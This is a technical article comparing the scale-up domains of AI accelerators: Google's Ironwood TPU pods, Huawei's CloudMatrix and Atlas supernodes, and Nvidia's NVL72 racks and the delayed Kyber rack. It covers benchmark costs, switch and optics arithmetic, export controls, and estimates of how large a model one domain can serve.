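Until September 2026, outsiders had little independent evidence on how TPUs compare with Nvidia's GPUs for serving models. Ibarra and colleagues then published the first results for Ironwood in SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. They ran Qwen3.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, at 8-bit precision, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. All three chips tested handled prefill and decode together and generated one token at a time.

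| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens/s per chip, at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 s | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Most of this advantage comes from Ironwood's lower price, since its output per chip was only 5% higher. The ratios imply that a B200 costs about 1.4 times as much per hour as an Ironwood chip, and a B300 about 1.9 times as much. At 100 tokens per second, Ironwood's tokens still cost 18% less than the B200's, but the same prices imply that it produced 14% fewer tokens per chip. The B200 was cheaper in a small range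 around a 30-second response time.

The prices are SemiAnalysis' estimates for a large company that buys the chips outright. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Google itself $1.03 per hour, and at that price the advantage at the slowest setting rises to 77% over the B200 and 130% over the B300.

Using 8-bit numbers favors Google because Blackwell GPUs work faster at 4 bits, which Ironwood does not support. Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia leads when it uses 4-bit numbers, but they chose 8 bits because 4-bit weights can make a model's answers worse. On the other hand, Google's software for outside customers was still in private beta and may improve.

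Ibarra and colleagues also compared Ironwood with the GB300 NVL72, but on less equal terms, because the Nvidia rack used separate GPUs for prefill and decode. Google uses this method internally but had not yet fully optimized it for customers. Even at Google's internal cost, Ironwood roughly matched the rack's output per dollar only at short and long response times. At response times in between, the rack produced about 30% more output per dollar. SemiAnalysis expects Google to close the gap with better software.

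None of these results tests the size of the pod. The Ironwood setups that Ibarra and colleagues describe split each copy of Qwen3.5 over eight devices, which is four chips out of a possible 9,216. The model didn't need more chips, because its 8-bit weights take up 397 GB, about half of the four chips' memory. Ibarra and colleagues say that a pod can spread experts over more than a thousand chips, far more than a 72-GPU rack allows. They also say that, in unpublished measurements, small expert exchanges often have lower delays in a torus than through Nvidia's switches. Testing whether either advantage makes serving cheaper would take a much larger model, spread over hundreds of TPUs.

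## Huawei's supernodes: many weaker chips joined by optics

Huawei builds large domains because its chips are weaker than Nvidia's. US export controls keep the Chinese company from using the most advanced chip factories, so it connects more accelerators than Nvidia does, with optical links that reach beyond one rack. Its 2025 CloudMatrix 384 uses switches to connect each of its 384 Ascend 910C chips to all the others, as an NVL72 rack does with its GPUs. Huawei calls such a domain a supernode or SuperPoD.

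### How 384 chips share one network

Huawei's account, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describes a system of 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs, four Kunpeng processors and seven switch chips. The other four hold 112 second-level switch chips, in seven groups of 16. Each switch chip in a server has one link to each chip in one of these groups. A second-level chip has 48 ports, one for each server, which limits the domain to 48 × 8 = 384 accelerators.

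This design needs many more switches than Nvidia's rack. CloudMatrix has 448 switch chips for 384 accelerators, while a GB200 NVL72 has 18 for 72. In return, it hardly matters which server a chip is in. Huawei reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and latency is less than a microsecond higher.

The racks are too far apart for copper, so the system needs 6,912 optical modules, each running at 400 gigabits per second, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. They count 14 modules per chip. If those are the two ends of seven links, each chip can send 350 gigabytes per second within the domain, and the remaining 1,536 modules serve the scale-out network. Across all 384 chips, the bandwidth within the domain is just over a petabit per second, which agrees with the figure in Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in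 *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*.

### One supernode against one rack

The table compares CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The 16-bit totals and Huawei's power figure come from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, and the 910C's memory figures come from Epoch AI's report on Huawei's chip roadmap.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | One 910C | One GB200 GPU |
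|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| HBM | 49 TB | 13.8 TB | 128 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth, each way | 134 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 0.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power | about 560 kW | 120–137 kW | 1.5 kW | 1.7–1.9 kW |

A single 910C is worse than a GB200 GPU on every measure of performance, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so it leads on every total except low-precision arithmetic. The 910C can't calculate with 4-bit numbers, and at 8 bits the whole system reaches about 580 petaflops, compared with 720 at 4 bits for the Nvidia rack.

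Most of these totals would be the same if the 384 chips sat in 48 unconnected servers, but joining them in one domain lets them all run a single copy of a model. The 10-trillion-parameter model from the first section takes up 10 TB when its weights are stored at 8 bits, as the 910C's limitation requires. The 384 chips can read those weights in 8.1 milliseconds, while 72 B200s need 8.7 milliseconds to read the same model at 4 bits. The larger domain therefore makes up for the 910C's slower memory and narrower choice of number formats when reading weights, provided the chips can exchange results quickly enough.

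The drawback is higher power use. Patel and colleagues estimate that CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack. It uses 2.5 times as much per operation and 1.9 times as much per TB/s of memory bandwidth, but only 1.2 times as much per terabyte of HBM.

Little of this power goes into the optics. Huawei uses linear modules, which leave out the signal-processing chip found in ordinary ones. Bernadskiy and colleagues, who work for the optics company Lightmatter, put the energy use of such a link at 13 picojoules per bit, including the electronics on the host chip. At that rate, 6,912 modules use about 36 kW, or 6% of the total. Without them, CloudMatrix would still use 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's rack. Most of the remaining gap must come from the accelerators, which are made on an older 7-nanometer process, and from the extra switches.

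### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Huawei tested the system on DeepSeek-R1 with 256 of the 384 chips. It used 160 for decode and split the other 96 into six groups for prefill. Each 910C package contains two dies, so the decode group had 320 dies, and each held one expert per layer. With prompts of 4,096 tokens and 8-bit weights, decode ran at these speeds:

| Speed for each user | Texts per chip | Tokens/s per chip |
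|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 96 | 1,943 |
| 41 tokens/s | 24 | 974 |
| 67 tokens/s | 8 | 538 |

These figures assume that 70% of the tokens the model drafts ahead are correct. For prefill, Huawei measured 5,655 tokens per second per chip. The 6,688 it advertises is a projection for perfectly balanced experts.

At the slowest setting, the large domain gives little visible advantage. DeepSeek's H800s, in eight-GPU servers joined by InfiniBand, averaged 1,850 tokens per second per GPU in production and reached 2,325 in a test. The 910C reached 84% of the H800's best result with about 76% of the H800's 8-bit computing speed. Similarly, the larger domain in Nvidia's racks mattered little when each user received 20 to 25 tokens per second.

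The network is faster than the H800's, though by less than its specifications suggest. With experts spread over 256 dies, sending tokens out and returning the results took 301 microseconds, compared with 554 on H800s. Tokens went out at 54 GB/s per die and came back at 103, although the links should allow about 175. Huawei acknowledges that its software for these exchanges scales poorly. Because the exchanges are already fairly short, overlapping them with arithmetic sped up decoding by only 6 to 9%, compared with 35% for a similar method on H100s.

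Huawei also tested 1,024-token prompts and answers, the lengths SemiAnalysis used for the GB200 rack, which allows a rough comparison. Each decode chip produced 2,733 tokens per second, at 21 tokens per second per user. With enough chips set aside for prefill, a full CloudMatrix would process about 1.4 million tokens per second, including prompts. The GB200 rack processed 1.0 million, at 25 tokens per second per user. Huawei's system would therefore process about 40% more tokens with four times the power. Nvidia's result benefited from 4-bit weights and software that was almost a year newer.

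The network also connects the 192 Kunpeng processors, so any accelerator can read stored KV caches from their memory. This helps when many prompts begin with the same text, as they do in long conversations. When the store already held caches for 90% of each prompt, prefill ran 2.28 times as fast as without the store. Reading the caches over the domain's links made prefill up to 1.52 times as fast as reading them over the ordinary data-center network.

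Large domains also let cloud providers pack jobs of different sizes more tightly. In Huawei's simulation, based on its own records of customer requests, jobs needed about ten neighboring chips on average. A domain of 384 chips kept over 94% of its chips allocated, while one of 224 kept under 91%.

### From 384 chips to thousands

In September 2025 Huawei announced two much larger supernodes. The Atlas 950 was planned for late 2026 with up to 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960 for late 2027 with up to 15,488. The Atlas 950 relies even more on the number of chips to make up for weaker ones. By Epoch AI's figures, its Ascend 950 chip does about 1 petaflop at 8 bits, a third less than the 910C, although it adds 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably because smaller dies are less likely to have defects. A full Atlas 950 built from the 950DT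 version, which has 144 GB of HBM, would have 1,180 TB of memory and do 8.2 exaflops at 8 bits. Google's Ironwood pod has only slightly more chips, 9,216, but does five times as much 8-bit arithmetic.

Huawei had more than 750 of its 384-chip systems in commercial use by July 2026, according to company figures reported in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). Customers include internet companies, telecom operators, banks, hospitals and manufacturers. By September Huawei had raised the count to more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all are full-size, they contain at least 384,000 chips, which is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March.

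There is much less evidence for the Atlas 950. Huawei first showed the machine publicly at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, as *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (Li, 2026) had said it would. The system on display had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets of 64, an eighth of the maximum of 8,192. Copper connects the chips inside a cabinet, and optics connect the cabinets. *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (TechNode, 2026) gives September 30 as the date when customers in China could start renting Ascend 950 clusters, and November 30 for customers abroad. These dates don't show that anyone is running all 8,192 chips as one domain.

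Sales outside China look doubtful. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had postponed them. Gibson (2026) reports in *Huawei shakes up AI with new server architecture* that a month later a Huawei employee in South Africa still expected an Atlas launch there by the end of the year. Huawei may be planning to rent out computing abroad while keeping most of the hardware in China.

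Huawei's next product, the Atlas 960E, launched in September 2026, connects up to 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the number the company's roadmap promised for the Atlas 960. It uses near-package optics (NPO), which put the optical transmitters on the circuit board close to the chip. Huawei says in a press release, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026), that 5,500 NPO units replace 48,000 pluggable modules, save more than 550 kW and double the time between faults. The saving works out to about 11.5 watts per pluggable module. By Lightmatter's figures, an ordinary module of that speed uses about 13 watts and a linear one about 6, so Huawei must be comparing the new optics with ordinary modules, not the linear ones used in CloudMatrix.

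### Has anyone trained a large model on one?

Huawei promotes its 384-chip system as able to train leading models, but no public evidence firmly ties a named large model to a supernode. The closest case is the Chinese delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Even if the claim is true, the domestic chips may not have been Ascends or been connected in large domains. A run of that size would need about 130 CloudMatrix systems, with a slower network between them.

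Software is one reason for the lack of examples. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Switching to new hardware is easier for serving a finished model than for training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already serve popular models but are only beginning to power training runs.

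### Do large domains get around export controls?

US rules are based on the performance of each chip, and Huawei's systems show how much performance a builder can recover by connecting more chips. Patel and colleagues call Huawei a generation behind in chips but arguably a generation ahead in scale-up networks. They add that the extra power these systems use is not a major obstacle in China, which has plenty of electricity. Liao argues in *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet* that Huawei has turned the gap between single chips into a systems engineering problem. Epoch AI is more skeptical of Huawei overall but agrees that large domains are arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

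But this strategy needs a lot of HBM, which Epoch AI identifies as the main limit on Huawei's output. For each petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic, CloudMatrix contains 2.1 times as much HBM as the GB200 rack. Chinese memory makers produce little of it, and much of Huawei's supply has come from smuggling and from a stockpile of Samsung memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and that Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million. On those estimates, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. With only Chinese-made HBM, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

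The shortage is visible in Huawei's data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equal to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that the power available for computing. They then estimated which chips filled the buildings from Huawei's chip sales over time, allowing four months for installation.

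Huawei's documents indicate that the Horinger site uses supernodes. If all its 910Cs are in CloudMatrix systems, it has about 273 domains, each larger than any that Nvidia sells. Yet about 450 NVL72 racks would match the whole site's computing power. Cottier and Bye put Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has since raised its estimate for the Tennessee site to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%, and to under 10% even at the top of the confidence interval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, while using twice as much power as today.

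Large domains therefore weaken export controls in one respect, by letting a Chinese operator with a few hundred working 910Cs serve a model too big for an eight-GPU server. They help much less with serving hundreds of millions of people or training a frontier model, because total output still depends on the number and quality of the chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. But by Epoch AI's estimates, an increase that large would take Huawei well past Nvidia's 2026 total. The paper's argument against selling Nvidia's H200 to China is more convincing. Three million H200s would provide more than three times the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, even though Nvidia's standard H200 server joins only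 eight chips in a domain.

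## Nvidia's plans for domains larger than a rack, and the Kyber delay

Google and Huawei connect accelerators across many racks, but as of December 2026 the largest domain Nvidia sells is one rack of 72 GPUs. In March 2026 Nvidia announced plans for domains of 144, 576 and 1,152 GPUs. In July SemiAnalysis reported that the 144-GPU rack, named Kyber, would arrive more than a year late and that the 576-GPU system would ship in small numbers at most.

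### The plan of March 2026

Nvidia calls its current rack design Oberon and its successor Kyber. Nvidia planned to offer Rubin Ultra, its GPU for 2027, in three domain sizes: 72 GPUs in one Oberon rack, 144 in one Kyber rack, or 576 in eight Oberon racks. A domain of eight Kyber racks would follow with Feynman, the next generation. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes another size, 288 GPUs, which Nvidia's suppliers had explored but Nvidia had not announced.

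| Name | GPUs | Racks | First GPU generation | Links inside a rack | Links between racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 | 1 Oberon | Blackwell | copper | none |
| NVL144 | 144 | 1 Kyber | Rubin Ultra | copper | none |
| NVL288 (not announced) | 288 | 2 Kyber | Rubin Ultra | copper | copper |
| NVL576 | 576 | 8 Oberon | Rubin Ultra | copper | optics |
| NVL1152 | 1,152 | 8 Kyber | Feynman | probably copper | optics |

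The last row is the least certain. Nvidia wrote that optics would connect the Kyber racks to one another, but Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, told financial analysts that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO" (co-packaged optics, which puts the optical transmitters inside the chip package). Patel and colleagues expect copper inside each rack because of cost and reliability, and warn that plans this far ahead are very likely to change.

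Kyber fits twice as many GPUs into a rack as Oberon by standing the compute blades upright, side by side. Each of its 36 compute blades holds four GPUs and two processors. Behind them are 12 switch blades with six switch chips each. The compute blades plug into the front of a large circuit board called a midplane, which replaces Oberon's copper cables, and the switch blades plug into the back. The rack needs two midplanes, one for each group of 18 compute blades. Kyber also takes in power at 800 volts instead of 54, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and so needs less copper.

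### What the numbers in the names count

The numbers in Nvidia's system names changed meaning between 2025 and 2026. When Nvidia first showed Kyber, in March 2025, it called the system Rubin Ultra NVL576. According to heise online's *Kyber Rack*, 576 was the number of compute dies, with four in each of 144 GPU packages. Vera Rubin's old name, NVL144, was also based on the number of dies.

| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning since March 2026 |
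|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | Vera Rubin: 72 packages in one rack | Rubin Ultra: 144 packages in one Kyber rack |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra: 144 packages in one Kyber rack | Rubin Ultra: 576 packages in eight Oberon racks |

Kyber has 144 packages in both years' plans, although its stated GPU count fell from 576 to 144. The NVL576 kept its name but grew fourfold. Nvidia mixes the two counts on its own pages. It updated a post from October 2025 with Vera Rubin's new name but left in a line about 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs in Kyber.

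The name "Vera Rubin POD" can also mislead. Nvidia advertises this group of 40 racks with 1,152 GPUs, as many as the planned NVL1152, but the GPUs are split among 16 NVL72 racks that exchange data over the scale-out network. The POD's largest domain therefore has 72 GPUs. A Google pod, by contrast, is a single domain.

### Why one layer of switches stops at 144 GPUs

A Rubin Ultra GPU can send 14.4 terabits per second (1.8 TB/s) over 72 lanes of 200 gigabits each. Patel and colleagues give each of Kyber's switch chips 144 such lanes. If every GPU has one lane to every switch, then

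144 GPUs × 72 lanes = 10,368 lanes = 72 switches × 144 lanes

and every port is in use.

These switch chips have no more capacity than the ones in a GB200 rack. They serve twice as many GPUs because each link is half as wide, at 200 gigabits per second instead of 400. Each GPU connects to more switches to make up for the lost bandwidth. Nvidia can't halve the link width again, because a link can't be narrower than one lane.

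A larger domain in which every GPU connects to every switch therefore needs switch chips with more ports. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia may have them. Their evidence from suppliers suggested a chip with 144 ports, but they considered that illogical and expected 288, which would be enough for the NVL288. With only 144 ports, the two racks would have less bandwidth between them, or some data would have to take a longer route.

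The same limit applies to UALink, an open standard that competes with NVLink. UALink allows domains of up to 1,024 accelerators, but each switch needs at least as many ports as the domain has accelerators (Fatima, Ta and Beckmann, 2026, *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods*).

For the NVL576, Nvidia chose to join the racks with a second layer of switches. The switches in each rack connect to its GPUs and to this second layer. With 144 ports per switch, two layers could in principle connect 10,368 GPUs at full bandwidth, so the limit becomes cost rather than the number of ports.

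To give every GPU its full bandwidth to other racks, each first-layer switch must split its ports evenly between GPUs and the second layer. The 576 GPUs have 41,472 lanes, so they need 576 switches in the first layer and 288 in the second. That is 1.5 switch chips per GPU, three times as many as in Kyber. Halving the bandwidth between racks, as Nvidia did in its abandoned 256-GPU network for the H100, would reduce the total to 576, or one per GPU.

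Nvidia has shown that a two-layer network of this size works with Polyphe, an internal prototype of the NVL576 that is built from GB200 GPUs and that Nvidia describes as fully functional. But the prototype doesn't show that customers would pay for such a system.

### A 256-chip domain with little memory

Nvidia also planned a larger domain that uses a different kind of chip and needs no switches. It paid $20 billion to license the designs of Groq, a chip startup, and hire most of its staff. The resulting LPX rack contains 256 of Groq's language processing units (LPUs), and direct links between racks can extend the domain.

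Patel and colleagues expected the production version to have 16 trays of 16 LPUs. Each LPU would connect directly to the 15 others in its tray and to one LPU in each of the other 15 trays. If those links join chips in matching positions, data could reach any chip in the rack in at most two hops. Further links would connect up to four racks, or 1,024 LPUs.

An LPU has only 500 MB of memory, but all of it is on the chip and much faster than HBM. A whole LPX rack holds 128 GB, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU. The rack has more than three times as many chips in one domain as an NVL72, but less than 1% of the memory. The 5 TB model from the first section would need 10,000 LPUs, or about 39 racks. Nvidia therefore pairs the two kinds of chip. GPUs store the KV caches and handle attention, while LPUs run the experts or a small model that drafts tokens ahead.

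### How much power the optics would use

Eight racks are too far apart for copper, so the NVL576 needs optics between them. A rough calculation shows why Nvidia would want to avoid ordinary pluggable modules. Finn's estimates, given earlier, put such modules at 16 to 22 picojoules per bit. At 20 picojoules, sending a Rubin Ultra GPU's full bandwidth over optics takes

14.4 × 10¹² bits per second × 20 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 288 watts

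in each direction, or 576 watts for both. This is a calculation from published figures, not a measurement, and it assumes that the GPU has its full bandwidth to other racks. For comparison, a whole Rubin GPU uses 1,800 to 2,300 watts. Over 576 GPUs, the optics would use 332 kW, more than one and a half Vera Rubin racks.

Co-packaged optics would use much less power. An electrical signal must cross a circuit board to reach a pluggable module at the edge, and the module needs a processor to clean it up. With the optics in the same package as the chip, the signal travels a much shorter distance and loses less strength. The Hot Chips tutorial estimates 5 to 10 picojoules per bit for co-packaged optics. At that rate, the same links would use 144 to 288 watts per GPU, counting both directions.

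The savings matter more as bandwidth grows. *Nvidia CPO roadmap positions TSMC COUPE for next AI infrastructure wave* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to raise rack bandwidth from about 130 TB/s with Blackwell to more than 1,000 TB/s with Feynman, counting both directions. If a Feynman rack has 144 GPUs, each will have about 7 TB/s, twice as much as Rubin Ultra. Pluggable optics for all of that bandwidth would use about 1.1 kW per GPU.

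Price is the other objection to pluggable modules. Patel and colleagues had earlier worked out a 576-GPU GB200 design that used them, and concluded that the modules made the system far too expensive. Polyphe also uses pluggable optics, which is acceptable in a prototype.

Co-packaged optics have begun to appear in the slower scale-out network. In November 2026 the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks at a site in Quebec with Nvidia's co-packaged optical switches. The companies call it the first large deployment to run production AI work, and expect lower power use and fewer interruptions (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*).

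The Lambda cluster is encouraging for the NVL576, but a scale-up network demands much more. A GB300 sends only 0.1 TB/s over the scale-out network, so 10,000 of them send about 1,000 TB/s. A single NVL576 would send about as much between its eight racks if every GPU had its full bandwidth. A fault would also do more harm, because GPUs using tensor or expert parallelism have to wait for every exchange.

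### Looking up addresses in another machine

Domains of this size also add delays that faster links can't remove. A message between two racks of an NVL576 would pass through three switches instead of one. At the 300 nanoseconds per switch that Fatima and colleagues assume, the two extra switches add 0.6 microseconds. A model with 61 layers and two exchanges per layer would take about 0.07 milliseconds longer per token, a small addition to the several milliseconds a token usually takes.

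Fatima and colleagues, from the University of Virginia and AMD, studied another source of delay. Every machine in a domain runs its own operating system, which assigns data to physical locations in its GPUs' memory. A GPU in another machine doesn't have access to these locations, so it sends its request with a network address. The receiving GPU must then look up the physical location. It keeps recent lookups in a small cache, but the first request for each 2 MB page of memory can require a search through five levels of tables.

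They simulated all-to-all exchanges among 8 to 64 GPUs, with four GPUs per machine, and compared them with an ideal system in which look-ups take no time. With 1 MB of data per GPU, look-ups made an exchange take up to 1.4 times as long. With 16 MB, it took about 1.1 times as long, because each look-up served many more requests. Expert exchange during decode falls within this range of data sizes, since each GPU in the earlier DeepSeek calculation sends about 2 MB per layer and gets 4 MB back.

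A bigger cache doesn't help with the first look-up. In a test with 32 GPUs, a cache with 32 entries worked as well as one with 32,768, because each sender uses only one page at a time. By the same logic, an NVL576 would need about 576 entries. That is slightly more than the 512 in the basic simulated design, but it should be easy to provide. Fatima and colleagues instead suggest having software request the first look-up while the GPUs are still computing, which would hide the delay.

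The real slowdown may well be smaller, because the simulation treats each exchange in isolation and starts with empty caches, whereas a busy server can reuse the same blocks of memory. Fatima and colleagues also had to base the look-up hardware on older GPU designs, because neither Nvidia nor the UALink standard gives much detail. Their result is a reason to write communication software carefully, but not a strong argument against domains of hundreds of GPUs.

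### The SemiAnalysis report of July 2026

SemiAnalysis reported in a series of posts on X on July 5 that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. It blamed the midplane, which "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint", as quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*.

The board is unusually complex. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) cites trade analyses that describe it as three 26-layer boards pressed together into one of 78 layers, with an area close to a square meter. The copper traces are at most 25 micrometers apart, and their impedance can vary by no more than 5%. A single bad trace could make a whole board unusable, which is probably why manufacturers find the boards so hard to produce in quantity.

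Going back to cables would be difficult. The same analyses estimate that Kyber would need more than 20,000 of them, which probably assumes that each pair of wires carries data one way. By the lane count above, Kyber would then need 20,736 pairs, compared with 10,368 if each pair carried data in both directions at once, as Patel and colleagues describe. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, adds that cables would make the rack over 30% heavier and badly weaken the signals.

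Nvidia's substitute, the NVL72x2, joined two back-to-back Oberon racks with copper. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia dropped it after cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden". The companies would have had to run and service two linked racks as one machine. They could object to an NVL288 made of two Kyber racks for the same reason.

SemiAnalysis expected the NVL576 to be late as well, or to ship only in small numbers, because co-packaged optics were not ready. This was less of a change, since Patel and colleagues had written in March that Nvidia would build the system in low volume for testing. They expected large numbers of optically linked domains only with Feynman.

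Nvidia also reportedly canceled the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* puts the real-world performance of the remaining two-die version at about half that of the four-die version. Even if Kyber arrives on time, it would have 288 compute dies instead of the 576 that Nvidia showed in 2025. The domain would still have 144 packages, so the reduction would not appear in a count of GPUs.

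### How believable is the delay?

Nvidia answered only, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware asked for details and got none, so it was unclear whether Nvidia meant its original schedule or one it had already revised. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) treats the statement as a denial of the delay. But Nvidia could also call its roadmap intact if it shipped Rubin Ultra in 72-GPU racks in 2027 and sold Kyber a year later.

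A week and a half after the report, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address the Kyber rumors (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). If Nvidia had a firm date for Kyber, he could have ended the speculation by giving it.

Most of the press coverage repeats the same posts, so it doesn't confirm them independently. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan said the problem was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap or its dominance of the market, but that doesn't establish when the rack will ship. Shares of several Asian suppliers fell by 10 to 18%, while Nvidia's barely moved. Some of the suppliers' shares had risen several hundred percent that year, and The Decoder cites an investor who attributed the falls mostly to profit-taking.

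The report is still more likely right than wrong. It names a specific part and a specific reason, and it fits what SemiAnalysis had written about optics before the delay. SemiAnalysis was also optimistic about Nvidia's sales. According to The Next Web, it expected Nvidia's data-center computing revenue to be 20% above Wall Street's forecasts for the second half of the fiscal year, and it expected Nvidia to make up for the Kyber delay by selling many more Oberon racks.

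Oberon racks are selling well. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion, about 17% of Nvidia's total revenue, in its first quarter on sale, which Nvidia reported in November (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia has little financial reason to rush a difficult new rack while customers are buying so many of the existing ones.

If the delay is real, the practical limit of an Nvidia domain will stay at 72 GPUs until 2028, as it has been since the first GB200 racks in 2024, apart from any test systems. Forecasts that base the size of future models on the size of Nvidia's domains would have to shift by at least a year. Competitors would also have more time to offer larger domains, and SemiAnalysis named AMD's MI500X and Google's TPU 8i as the likely beneficiaries.

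As far as public reports show, Nvidia had not given a new date for Kyber by early December 2026. It used the name again on December 1, when Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for data centers in orbit. Kyber Galaxy is a radiation-tolerant version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, about a third the size of the ground system, according to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达在华盛顿GTC发布多项突破*. It has 72 GPUs and is unrelated to the delayed 144-GPU rack.

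## A worked estimate: how large a model one domain can serve

The Kyber delay matters to forecasters who predict the size of future models from the size of future domains. The most detailed public forecast of this kind comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. In 2026 he estimated that the largest models would grow from 10 trillion total parameters that year to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. His forecast for each year is the smaller of two limits: the largest model that the domains of the time can serve at a useful speed, and the largest that a leading lab has enough computing power to train well.

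### From memory to model size

*Token economics* (2026), a blog post about the cost of serving models, explains the first limit. Computing power limits a model's active parameters, and domain size limits its total parameters, because one all-to-all exchange has to reach all the experts. The chip designer Reiner Pope points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that every decode step also has to read all the weights.

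A model too big for one domain can run across several in a pipeline, but their reading times add up. The speed that users expect therefore limits how long the pipeline can be and how large a model it can serve.

Nesov targets 80 tokens per second per user. He assumes the model drafts tokens ahead and three are accepted per pass, so each pass can take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds. Let T be the time a chip needs to read all its HBM. The chips in a domain read all their memory stacks in parallel, so T is the same for one stack as for the whole rack. Half of the HBM holds weights and half holds KV caches.

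In a pipeline of N domains, each domain works on one Nth of the users at a time. It reads all of its weights but only one Nth of its caches, which takes

T/2 + T/(2N)

A pass through all N domains takes N times as long, or (N + 1) × T/2. This has to fit into 37.5 milliseconds, so

N + 1 ≤ 75 ms ÷ T

Only half of the memory holds weights, but each byte holds two 4-bit weights, so the largest possible number of parameters equals the pipeline's total HBM in bytes.

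A GB200, for example, has 192 GB of HBM and reads it at 8 TB/s, so T is 24 milliseconds. Dividing 75 by 24 gives 3.1, which allows two racks. Together they have 27.6 TB of HBM, enough for 27.6 trillion parameters.

| Domain | T | Domains in the pipeline | HBM per domain | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 20 ms | 2 | 0.64 TB | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 TB | 1.1 trillion |
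| GB200 NVL72 | 24 ms | 2 | 13.8 TB | 27.6 trillion |
| GB300 NVL72 | 36 ms | 1 | 20.7 TB | 20.7 trillion |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 13 ms | 4 | 20.7 TB | 83 trillion |
| Kyber, as planned in 2025 | 13 ms | 4 | 111 TB | 442 trillion |

The reading times are about right. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* gives the GB200 rack 13.4 TB of HBM and the GB300 rack 20.7 TB, both with 576 TB/s of bandwidth, so reading all of the memory takes 23 and 36 milliseconds respectively. Nesov's figure for the H100 is a little optimistic, since the chip's actual bandwidth implies about 24 milliseconds, but this still allows two servers.

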